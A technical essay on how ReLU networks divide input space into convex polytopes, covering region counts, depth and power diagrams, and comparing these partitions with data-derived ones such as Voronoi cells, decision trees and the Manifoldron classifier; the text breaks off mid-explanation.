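# ReLU networks as partitions of input space, and whether partitions drawn from data can match them

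## How a ReLU network divides its input space

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which every hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks, which are among the most common in machine learning, divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided pieces. Inside each piece, the network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights, which moves the pieces.

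Decision trees also divide up input space, as do nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new input the label of the closest training example. A network's boundaries come from its trained weights, while a nearest-neighbour classifier's come from the training examples themselves. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Manifoldron* that trained boundaries make models hard to interpret, inflexible, and prone to shortcuts (rules that work on the training data because of an incidental cue), and they proposed a classifier that draws its boundaries directly from the data. Whether such a classifier could do as well as a network depends first on what the two kinds of pieces look like, which an example with two inputs is enough to show.

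### From units to polytopes

If a network takes two numbers, x and y, each input is a point in the plane. A unit in the first layer computes z = w₁x + w₂y + b and outputs max(0, z). Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. The points where z = 0 form a straight line. On one side of the line the unit is off and outputs 0; on the other side it is on and outputs z. If the network takes more than two numbers, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and each side of the hyperplane is a half-space.

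Suppose the first layer has three units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, y), h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1).

Their lines are the two axes and the diagonal through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which cut the plane into 7 regions, the most that three lines can make. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the classical formula for the number of regions. For m lines in general position, it comes to 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2, which is 7 for three lines and 11 for four.

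The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the point (0.2, 0.3) has the pattern 110, because both coordinates are positive and their sum is below 1. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. The region for 110 is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three units could have eight patterns, but no input has the pattern 001, because x and y would both have to be at or below zero while adding up to more than 1. The network therefore has seven activation regions.

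An activation region always has flat sides and no dents, even in a deep network, because it is the set of inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per unit. In the first layer, each unit's state is one linear inequality in the input, z > 0 or z ≤ 0. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, every unit that is off contributes zero and every unit that is on contributes an affine function of the input. The weighted sum in any second-layer unit is therefore also an affine function of the input, so that unit's state is one more linear inequality in the same coordinates. The same argument applies to each later layer. When the pattern is fixed in every layer, the whole network is a single affine function.

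Each inequality picks out a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex: the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The resulting shape is a convex polytope. (Some mathematicians keep "polytope" for bounded shapes and call the rest polyhedra, but many writers on ReLU networks use it for both.)

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the affine function out in closed form. For two hidden layers, let v be the input vector, W₁, W₂ and W₃ the weight matrices, b₁, b₂ and b₃ the biases, and D₁ and D₂ diagonal matrices with the pattern's ones and zeros on the diagonal. As long as the pattern holds, multiplying by D does exactly what the ReLU does, so

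output = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁v + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The slope of the network throughout the region is exactly the product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Little of this depends on the particular architecture. Hanin and Rolnick prove the convexity result for any piecewise-linear activation, including the "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, note that their polytope-by-polytope analysis extends to networks with convolutional and max-pooling layers.

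### What a second layer adds

A second-layer unit also switches along a line, but the line bends. Let f = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, and add a fourth unit, h₄ = max(0, f − 1/2), which switches where f = 1/2. Because f is a different affine function in each of the seven regions, the switching line has to be worked out region by region.

| First-layer pattern | Region | f in that region | Where h₄ switches |
|---|---|---|---|
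| 000 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 | nowhere: always off |
| 100 | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x | x = 1/2 |
| 010 | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | y | y = 1/2 |
| 110 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x + y | x + y = 1/2 |
| 101 | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − 2y | x + 2y = 3/2 |
| 011 | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − 2x − y | 2x + y = 3/2 |
| 111 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y | x + y = 3/2 |

The pieces in regions 100, 110 and 010 join end to end. One comes up from below along x = 1/2 as far as the point (1/2, 0), the next runs diagonally to (0, 1/2), and the last goes off to the left along y = 1/2. The other three pieces form a second curve further out, with bends at (3/2, 0) and (0, 3/2). The two curves never meet, and h₄ is on in the band between them. So one unit has a boundary in two separate parts, which between them cross six of the seven regions and cut each in two. That makes 7 + 6 = 13 activation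 regions. (Of the 16 conceivable patterns for four units, the three missing ones are 001 with h₄ on or off, and 000 with h₄ on.)

The pattern 1101 illustrates the earlier argument. It stands for the inequalities x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 and x + y > 1/2, which enclose a strip of the triangle next to the diagonal. On that strip, h₄ equals x + y − 1/2. At (0.4, 0.4), for example, both the network and the formula give 0.3.

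The example is not unusual. Hanin and Rolnick describe the boundaries of deeper units as "bent hyperplanes" and show that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a similar example with three first-layer lines, one second-layer unit and 13 regions, but their fourth boundary forms a closed ring around the middle region without dividing it. They remark that a bent hyperplane can also be disconnected. In *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, Huang (2026) proves that a single deep unit can generate surfaces that share no points, as h₄ does here.

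Four straight lines divide a plane into at most 11 regions, but four ReLU units in two layers have produced 13. This is a small example of a difference in expressiveness, meaning the range of functions a class of models can represent and how many units (or, for other models, data points) each function requires. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) traces the practice of measuring expressiveness by the number of regions to two 2014 papers.

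The number of regions is a rough measure, partly because the regions can't vary independently. Thirteen affine functions of x and y have 39 coefficients, but the example's hidden layers contain only 13 weights and biases (nine in the first layer, four in the second), and the output layer adds a few more. Tilting one first-layer line changes every region along it. The measure is also rough because, as Hanin and Rolnick stress, networks in practice learn only some of the functions they can express. Small trained networks have partitions like the example's, but with more regions. Xu and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 20 units on two-dimensional data and found 91 polytopes in the square they were studying. Another network, with layers of 10 and 5 units, had 41.

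### Activation regions and linear regions

Nothing so far depends on how the output layer uses the four units. Suppose it uses only h₄. The output is then constant wherever h₄ is off, even across the first-layer lines that run through that part of the plane. That part consists of two patches, one around the lower-left quadrant and one beyond the outer curve. The six pieces in the band between them have six different slopes. Counting pieces from the network's output alone therefore gives 8, not 13.

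These 8 patches are the linear regions. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function, and it may contain several activation regions. The patch at the lower left contains four, and the outer patch contains three. If the output layer also takes h₁, h₂ and h₃ as inputs, with randomly chosen weights, each of the 13 activation regions becomes a separate linear region.

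Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions. They also prove that, for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close. The example is extreme because its second layer has a single unit, so the whole layer is off whenever that unit is off. A layer being off is one of the two ways Hanin and Rolnick give for regions to merge. The other is that neighbouring regions happen to have the same slope.

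Many authors still treat the terms as synonyms. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, assigns each linear region its own activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues sorted 22 papers by their definition of "linear region" and found six that are not equivalent. They report that the confusion has led to minor errors in earlier work. On the example above, the six definitions give 13, 13, 8, 8, 8 and 7, so a published region count is hard to interpret without its definition. The first two definitions count activation regions, and the middle three count connected pieces of the function in slightly different senses. The last doesn't require a region to be connected, so the two constant patches count as one region.

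### The same plane, cut by other models

Now suppose there is no network, only three labelled training points at the corners of the triangle: A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training point. The inputs closer to A than to any other training point form A's Voronoi cell. An input v is closer to p than to q when |v − p|² < |v − q|². Expanding both sides cancels the |v|² terms and leaves a linear inequality, so Voronoi cells have flat sides and are convex polytopes, like activation regions. A's cell is the set where x < 1/2 and y < 1/2, and the line x = y separates B's cell from C's beyond the point (1/2, 1/2).

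A fourth training point at D = (2, 2) creates a wedge-shaped cell between those of B and C and leaves A's cell unchanged. The network lacks this local behaviour, in which a new example changes the partition only near itself. However, the model has to keep all its examples, and the label is constant across each cell.

A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold. *On the Consistency of a Random Forest Algorithm* (2020) describes a recursive construction in which each step takes an existing cell and makes the split that scores best on some criterion. For A, B and C, a tree might split first at x = 1/2 and then, on the left side only, at y = 1/2. This gives three boxes, each containing one training point and open-ended on at least one side. The tree and the nearest-neighbour rule both label all three points correctly, but their predictions differ elsewhere. For example,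 the point (0.6, 0.9) is closest to C, but the tree puts it in the box with B.

A ReLU network can follow the diagonal x + y = 1 with one unit, while a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of boxes, and a finer staircase needs more splits. However, a tree's output can jump at a threshold, whereas a ReLU network is continuous, so its output can change steeply but not jump. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, and overlaying their boxes divides the space into smaller ones.

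A triangulation is made of simplices whose corners are training points. In D dimensions, a simplex is the convex hull of D + 1 points in general position, which is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in three-dimensional space. The usual choice is the Delaunay triangulation, which divides the convex hull of the data so that no data point lies inside the circle (in higher dimensions, the sphere) through any simplex's corners. For the points A, B, C and D, it consists of the triangles ABC and BCD. Splitting the same area along AD instead would violate this condition, because the circle through A, B and D contains C.

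If every training point has a number attached, exactly one affine function on each triangle matches the numbers at its three corners, and the functions on neighbouring triangles agree along their shared edge. Together they form a continuous piecewise-linear function, the same kind that a ReLU network computes. The triangles stop at the outermost data points, so the model needs a further rule for inputs outside them, such as (−1, −1).

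### What "non-parametric" means

All these models divide the plane into convex polytopes, so the shape of the pieces does not distinguish a network from the others. Writers usually distinguish parametric from non-parametric models, but they do so in two different ways.

In statistics, a model is usually called parametric if its number of parameters is fixed and non-parametric if that number grows with the training data. *The Challenge of Machine Learning in Space Weather Nowcasting and Forecasting* (2019) uses this definition and classes neural networks as parametric. Non-parametric models can still have parameters, but there is no fixed limit on how many, as *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) points out. Nearest-neighbour models are non-parametric by this definition, and so are decision trees, since more data allows more splits. *Decision Trees*, a page in the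 documentation of the scikit-learn software library, also calls them non-parametric. *The Future of Data Analysis in the Neurosciences* (2016) lists random forests, nearest-neighbour estimators and kernel support vector machines as non-parametric. Kernel support vector machines are classifiers that can draw curved boundaries by measuring how similar an input is to selected training points.

Wang and colleagues classify models differently, by whether they encode their decision boundaries in parameters or partition the space directly with the training data. They count trees and forests as parametric, along with neural networks. This is defensible because a tree's learned thresholds define its boundaries, so the trained tree no longer needs the training data.

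Other entries in their list are harder to defend. They count the kernel support vector machine as parametric, although a trained one keeps some of the training points and uses them in every prediction. They count naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, as non-parametric, although its common forms reduce the data to a few summary figures per class, whose number does not grow with the number of examples. Neither test produces exactly their list.

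In a parametric partition, a fixed number of trained parameters, such as a network's weights, determines the regions. In a data-derived partition, such as a set of Voronoi cells or a triangulation, the model builds the regions from stored training points. Decision trees fit neither definition well. A tree gains thresholds as the data grow, and the data determine their positions, but the finished tree stores no training points.

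Whether partitions drawn from data can match a network depends partly on how trees are classified. If forests count as drawn from data, every dataset on which they perform as well as networks is evidence that such partitions can match a network. If forests count as parametric, the same results only compare two parametric models and don't help answer the question, so the evidence has to come from nearest neighbours, triangulations and related methods.

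Views on drawing partitions from data tend to fall into three groups. Wang and colleagues want to draw the partition directly from the data because they think trained boundaries cause opacity, rigidity and shortcuts. Others would study the features a network learns instead of its partition, because they think its advantage lies in the representation these features give it for comparing inputs. Some doubt that the two kinds of model are distinct, since one can often be rewritten as the other.

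## How many regions a network makes, and what shape they have

Four ReLU units arranged in two layers made 13 regions, while the same four in a single layer could have made at most 11. This advantage of depth can become enormous, but mainly when mathematicians choose the weights by hand. Trained networks make far fewer regions than they could, and in small experiments they made about as many as a single layer with the same number of units.

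### The largest possible number

For a single layer, the formula for lines in a plane extends to any number of inputs. With d inputs, n units give n hyperplanes, which divide the space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Hyperplanes in general position always reach this maximum. (In the plane, that means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.) If there are no more units than inputs, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern occurs. If there are many more units than inputs, it grows roughly like nᵈ/d!.

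For deep networks, researchers have bounds on the maximum. It can't exceed 2ᴺ for N units, since there are only that many patterns. From the other side, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some choice of weights always does at least this well:

(⌊n₁/d⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋)ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)].

Here L is the number of hidden layers, n₁ to n_L are their widths (each at least d), and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

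A ReLU network with two inputs and three layers of 4 units can make at least 4 × 4 × 11 = 176 regions. The first two layers each contribute a factor of (4/2)² = 4, and the last contributes 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. With all 12 units in one layer, the network can make at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 regions.

That comparison slightly favors the deep network, because its hidden layers have 52 weights and biases and the single layer has only 36. One layer of 18 units has 54 and can make 172 regions, so with nearly equal parameter counts the deep network's advantage at this size is slight. The advantage grows quickly as layers are added. Six layers of 4 units can make at least 11,264 regions with 112 parameters, while one layer of 37 units has 111 parameters and can make only 704.

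*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) gives an earlier bound without the exponent d. That bound guarantees only 44 regions for the network with three layers of 4 units, so it doesn't show that depth helps in networks this small.

### Why depth multiplies pieces

A layer can fold its input space, and whatever the next layer draws then appears on both sides of the fold. For a single input x between 0 and 1, two units are enough:

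t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. The inputs x and 1 − x give the same value, as if the interval were a strip of paper folded in the middle. If a second layer applies t to the result, the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. After k layers it has 2ᵏ pieces.

Matus Telgarsky used sawtooth functions of this kind to prove that depth can reduce the number of units a network needs. With one input, a single layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs 1,023 units to reproduce the sawtooth that ten layers of two units each make. More generally, some functions that deep networks represent efficiently require exponentially more units in shallow ones (Berzal, 2026, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*).

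Montúfar and colleagues fold along every coordinate at once. They give each of the d inputs its own ⌊n/d⌋ units, which fold that axis into ⌊n/d⌋ segments. The folds form ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ boxes, and the layer maps all of them onto the same box. In the example with three layers of 4 units, each of the first two layers maps 4 boxes onto one. Together, these two layers map 16 patches of the plane onto the same region, and the last layer's four lines cut each patch into 11 pieces.

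The 176 regions are therefore 16 copies of one pattern, some of them mirrored. Changing one copy changes the others, so the extra regions help only if the target function repeats itself in a matching way. Montúfar and colleagues point out that these constructions keep their number of regions under small changes to the weights. Randomly chosen weights would therefore have a nonzero, though perhaps very small, chance of producing that many regions.

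### Which functions a ReLU network can represent

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function. Conversely, any continuous piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces is the output of some ReLU network. In 2018, Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee proved that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough for d-dimensional inputs, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Their proof uses a 2005 theorem that every such function is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the largest of d + 1 affine functions. One hidden layer can compute the larger of two numbers, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). A network can therefore compute the largest of d + 1 numbers by comparing them in pairs, keeping the larger of each pair, and repeating until one remains, with one hidden layer per round.

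In *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Hertrich and colleagues described the maximum as in some sense the hardest function of this kind, and conjectured that no network could compute it with fewer hidden layers than the tournament. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by showing that ⌈log₃(d − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough for d ≥ 3 inputs. That reduces the number of hidden layers from 4 to 3 for ten inputs, and from 10 to 8 for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

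The key step is a formula that computes the largest of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. It adds five terms, subtracts four others and halves the result. Each term is a maximum over sums of two of the numbers (or one number doubled), and is simple enough for two layers to compute. If x₁ is the largest number, eight of the nine terms cancel in pairs and the remaining one equals 2x₁. By symmetry, the same happens for x₂, x₃ and x₄. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, so adding five and subtracting four leaves 2x₅.

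The minimum depth needed for exact representation is still unknown. Bakaev and colleagues know of no function that provably needs more than two hidden layers, and they leave open whether two are enough for the largest of six numbers. One hidden layer is not enough, although it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Dereich and Kassing (2021) describe in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* how full hyperplanes separate the pieces in a one-layer network. A pyramid standing on a flat plane has creases that stop, so a single layer cannot produce it exactly.

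These theorems concern only depth, and a network that shallow may still need a huge number of units. The best bound that Bakaev and colleagues cite for the number of maximum terms grows like p^(d+1), where p is the number of different affine functions among the pieces. The network can be much smaller if the function comes with a triangulation. According to *Triangulating PL functions and the existence of efficient ReLU DNNs* (2025), a continuous function that is linear on each of n simplices and zero elsewhere is a sum of at most 2n pyramid-like functions, each of which a network can compute at a depth of about 2 log₂ d. A ReLU network can therefore represent such a function on a triangulation of the training data, with a size proportional to the number of simplices.

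### What networks make in practice

Hanin and Rolnick studied how many regions a network has on average when its weights are random, as they are before training. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the average number of regions crossed by a straight line through input space grows in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. *Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) extends the analysis to d dimensions. For a network of N units, with N larger than d, the average is at most of the order of (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. Apart from T, the count for a single layer of N units grows in the same way. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, summarises both papers.

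The sawtooth exceeds this limit because it is so steep. Its slope doubles with every layer and reaches 1,024 after ten, and Hanin and Rolnick's count depends on the size of the gradients at individual units. Ordinary random weights don't usually produce slopes this steep.

Training could in principle produce the folds that random weights lack. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points, with five runs for each architecture, and listed every region. The table below compares their averages for networks with two inputs with the theoretical figures from the two formulas above.

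| Hidden layers | Regions some weights can reach | Regions after training | One layer with as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| 2 of 8 | at least 592 | 135 | 137 |
| 4 of 4 | at least 704 | 88 | 137 |
| 3 of 4 | at least 176 | 58 | 79 |
| 4 of 16 | at least 35.9 million | 2,128 | 2,081 |

The trained networks have far fewer regions than their depth allows. The wide ones are within a few per cent of the single-layer count, and the narrow ones fall below it. With five inputs, networks with four layers of 16 units averaged about 5 million regions, compared with 8.3 million for a single layer of 64. Hanin and Rolnick's conclusion therefore seems to hold after training, at least for these networks.

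However, these are tiny networks on an easy task, and they may not have needed more regions. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) trained two identical networks, each with six layers of 256 units, to trace the outline of a different shape. The network with the more convoluted outline made a much denser partition. The table therefore doesn't establish a fixed limit on how many regions training can produce.

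According to *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), most regions also contain no data, and in networks of even modest depth the number of occupied regions approaches the number of samples. Almost every example then has a region to itself, as each training point does in a Voronoi diagram, but the network also has a great many empty regions in between.

### Faces and neighbours

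A region in a network with N units can have up to N faces, one per unit. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) constructed networks in which the average region has close to one face per first-layer unit. In their networks, the first-layer hyperplanes form a many-sided cone, and the second layer slices the cone repeatedly without cutting anything outside it.

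In ordinary networks they found simple regions instead, both before and after training. They counted a region as simple if it had fewer faces than half the number of units, a generous standard that a region with 499 faces would meet in a network of 1,000 units. They explain that regions become small as layers accumulate, and that two boundaries from later layers rarely cross inside the same small region, so each new cut tends to leave the pieces no more complicated than before.

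Gaines and Bi proved a sharper result. For all but a negligible set of weights, the average number of neighbours per region is at most 2d, however wide or deep the network is. (Each face leads to exactly one neighbour, so counting neighbours and counting faces come to the same thing.)

The proof builds the partition one unit at a time. Let R be the number of regions and F the number of faces between them. Every face belongs to two regions, so a region has 2F/R faces on average, and we need to show that F never exceeds dR. Suppose the next unit's boundary passes through p regions and crosses q existing faces.

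- It splits p regions in two, so R grows by p.
- It adds p faces of its own, one inside each region it splits, and it cuts q old faces in two. F therefore grows by p + q.
- The boundary is itself a surface of dimension d − 1, divided into p pieces that meet along q edges. If the theorem already holds in d − 1 dimensions, then q is at most (d − 1)p.

F therefore grows by at most dp while R grows by p, so F can't exceed dR. In the earlier example with four units, the three first-layer lines make 7 regions and 9 faces. The fourth unit's boundary crosses six regions and bends at four points, so p = 6 and q = 4. This gives 13 regions and 19 faces, so each region has 2.9 neighbours on average, below the limit of 4.

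Fan and colleagues' cone doesn't contradict the theorem, because it requires many hyperplanes to pass through a single point, a case Gaines and Bi exclude. With generic weights, there must be enough regions with few faces to bring the average number of faces down.

Their other theorem says that getting from any region to any other requires crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. With one layer, a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once, so it crosses at most m faces and passes through at most m + 1 regions. Within each of these regions, the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the path crosses each at most once. Each further layer multiplies the maximum number of regions on the path by m + 1 in the same way. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

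In the experiments, the average number of neighbours came close to its limit. With four layers of 16 units and five inputs, it was 9.8, and the limit is 10. A simplex in a five-dimensional triangulation has at most d + 1 = 6 neighbours. The longest distance between regions stayed far below its theoretical limit of 83,521 crossings. For the same four layers, it was estimated at about 81 crossings with two inputs and 71 with five, although the number of regions rose from about 2,000 to 5 million.

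Gaines and Bi also examined which regions contain real data, using networks trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and Californian house prices. For the two image datasets they analysed only the last layers, on 5 and 10 learned features. Regions that contain training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours, so they are not typical of the partition. In the two classification tasks they were also more often unbounded, which may mean that the network concentrates its small regions between the classes, near the decision boundary. Gaines and Bi cannot yet fully explain why training puts data in regions with so many neighbours.

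### Each layer as a weighted Voronoi diagram

Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk treat networks as splines, which are functions built from simple pieces that join continuously. They used this to derive a close link between a network's partition and the Voronoi cells of a nearest-neighbour classifier. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) showed that each layer's partition is a power diagram.

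A power diagram has a set of centres c, each with a weight r, and an input v belongs to the centre for which |v − c|² − r is smallest. If all the weights are equal, this is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Increasing a centre's weight enlarges its cell. The cells are convex polytopes for the same reason that Voronoi cells are.

A ReLU layer partitions its input space into a power diagram in which each activation pattern has a centre. This follows from the sum of the units' outputs. Each unit outputs the larger of 0 and its weighted sum z, so the total is the largest sum of z's that any set of units can give, and the units that are on form that set. For any set of units, the z's add up to an affine function c·v + b of the input v, where c is the sum of the units' weight vectors and b is the sum of their biases. Expanding the square shows that the set with the largest c·v + b is also the set with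 the smallest |v − c|² − r, where r = |c|² + 2b.

The first layer of the earlier example had the units max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, x + y − 1). The pattern 110 has its centre at (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), with weight 2. The pattern 001 has the same centre, but its bias of −1 reduces the weight to 0. Every input therefore has a smaller power distance to 110 than to 001, which again shows that no input has the pattern 001.

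The partition in this example differs from a nearest-neighbour partition in two ways. First, the centre (1, 1) lies outside its own cell, where x + y is at most 1, whereas a training point always lies inside its own Voronoi cell. Second, the centres are sums of trained weight vectors, not examples. A layer with m units builds its 2ᵐ candidate centres from only m weight vectors, so the centres can't be placed independently. Later layers then subdivide each cell with its own power diagram.

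### How the regions change during training

As training moves the boundaries, the number of regions near the data can rise or fall. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* tracks this number on two-dimensional slices of input space that pass through images of digits and clothing. It compares supervised networks, which learn from labels, with self-supervised ones, which instead learn to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image.

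On the digits, one supervised method increased its number of regions by 137% within ten epochs (passes through the training data). The self-supervised networks lost regions early on, then gained them slowly or hardly at all. By the end of training, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions in the slice and 88.0% accuracy. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that pushes different images apart, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy.

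The muthors call these accuracies comparable and suggest that region measures can reliably indicate how good a representation is.

Their own figures give reasons for doubt. On the digits, MoCo, another self-supervised method, had twice as many regions as SimCLR but only 66.4% accuracy. On the clothing images, a supervised network with about half as many regions as the classifier was more accurate.

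The count was more useful as a warning of collapse, a failure in which a self-supervised network gives every image nearly the same representation. Muthivhi and van Zyl, who ran the study, deliberately caused a collapse by removing a component that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, only 5% of the initial regions were left. The usual warning sign, a shrinking spread of the representations, began to appear only around step 400.

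A network may also have fewer regions during grokking, when it starts to do well on new data long after fitting its training data. Muthivhi and van Zyl cite a 2024 paper by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk as finding that this late improvement happens at reduced complexity.

### What exact counting costs

Finding the region that contains a given input takes only one ordinary pass through the network. The pass gives the activation pattern, which determines the region's inequalities and the affine function the network computes there, and these are enough to explain a single prediction.

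To list all the regions, Gaines and Bi start from one, find its neighbours, then find theirs, and so on. For every region they solve one small optimisation problem per unit, to check whether that unit's boundary forms a face of the region. Their largest networks took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. For the photograph and house-price networks, which had 128 hidden units each, they stopped the search after 8 million regions, before the list was complete.

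SplineCam avoids most of this computation by working on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. It cuts the slice along the first layer's lines, then cuts each piece along the second layer's lines, and continues through the network. Humayun and colleagues found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 units with about 8,000 inputs. For an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 regions took about seven minutes. The result is exact for the slice but leaves out every region the slice doesn't pass through.

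### Networks that are not piecewise linear

These results all depend on piecewise linear activations. Gaines and Bi say that their theorems have no immediate implications for networks with other nonlinearities. The theory therefore does not cover many current networks, including most large language models.

GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its curve is smooth, so a GELU unit has no exact boundary between on and off. Far from zero, the two functions almost agree. At z = 3, GELU gives about 2.996 and ReLU gives 3; at z = −3, GELU gives about −0.004 and ReLU gives 0. One can therefore think of a GELU unit as having a blurred boundary. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work that replaces a smooth activation with a piecewise-linear approximation and counts the regions of the approximation. That count depends on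 how fine the approximation is as well as on the network.

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention computes mixing weights from the input and multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input, so its output is generally not affine on any region, however small. If the transformer's feed-forward layers use ReLU, each of them still divides its own input space into polytopes. The formulas above apply to each of those layers, but not to the whole map from the text to the model's answer.

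## The case for drawing the partition from the data

Wang and colleagues criticize trained boundaries on three grounds, and they designed a classifier, the Manifoldron, to avoid these problems. They released the work as a preprint before publishing it in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2024.

### Three charges against trained boundaries

The first criticism is "compromised interpretability". As a network gets deeper, or as a single decision tree grows into a forest, it becomes harder to see how any one parameter shapes the boundary. Wang and colleagues accept that the states of all the units determine each polytope and its affine function, so listing every polytope with its function would in theory explain a network completely. They consider this unrealistic because the computation grows exponentially with the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick's average count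 of polytopes grows more slowly, as the number of units raised to the number of inputs, so the exponential estimate is too pessimistic for networks with only a few inputs. With hundreds of inputs, listing the polytopes is impractical under either estimate.

They also object that each type of model forces its boundaries into a generic form, which may not suit a complicated pattern. A single decision tree cuts only horizontally and vertically, and a network cuts in a hierarchy that tends to produce "cobweb-like" boundaries. A triangulation has a generic form too, with flat faces whose corners are training points. Since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, the objection is really about how many units, splits or examples each form needs for a given pattern.

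The remaining charge is that training can produce shortcuts, which are rules based on incidental cues. Training a network means searching for weights that make a loss (a measure of error on the training data) small. If a shortcut fills a wide basin in the loss landscape, the search easily ends there. For example, if someone shifted every handwritten 0 to the left of its image and every 1 to the right, a network could probably learn to classify the digits by position alone. A model built by geometry doesn't minimise a loss, so it can't settle in such a basin, although the position of the digits is still in its data.

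Models that work directly from the data, such as nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, already exist, and Wang and colleagues think they avoid or at least reduce these problems. But they consider such models too weak, because the models either oversimplify or ignore the manifold structure of the data. A manifold here is a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable lie near a closed loop in a space with one dimension per pixel. The nearest-neighbour rule compares a new photograph with individual old ones and doesn't use the loop they form.

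### How the Manifoldron classifies

Training handles one class at a time, starting with the Delaunay triangulation of that class's examples. The triangulation fills the convex hull of its points, so if the examples form a ring, the triangles also cover the hole.

The program then trims the triangulation. It finds each example's nearest neighbours (14 by default) and deletes every simplex whose corners are not neighbours of one another. This removes the long triangles across the hole of the ring and keeps the short ones along the ring.

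Because the rule counts neighbours instead of measuring distance, it adapts to the density of the data. If the search runs within each class, however, the rule removes nothing from a class of 15 or fewer examples, since each example is among the 14 nearest to every other. Wang and colleagues show on a spiral that too few neighbours break the shape into fragments or leave no triangles at all, while too many fill the gaps between its turns.

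The remaining simplices have an outer surface, called the envelope. To find it, the program counts how many of these simplices each face belongs to. A face shared by two simplices is interior, and a face that belongs to only one is part of the envelope. If points A, B, C and D from the earlier example were all in one class, the triangles ABC and BCD would share the edge BC, and the other four edges would form the envelope. The envelope of a trimmed ring has two parts, one around the outside and one around the hole.

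To classify a new input, the program first checks whether it lies inside a simplex, using barycentric coordinates. These are the weights, adding up to 1, with which the simplex's corners average to the given point. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) has the coordinates (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), because

1/2 × (0, 0) + 1/4 × (4, 0) + 1/4 × (0, 4) = (1, 1).

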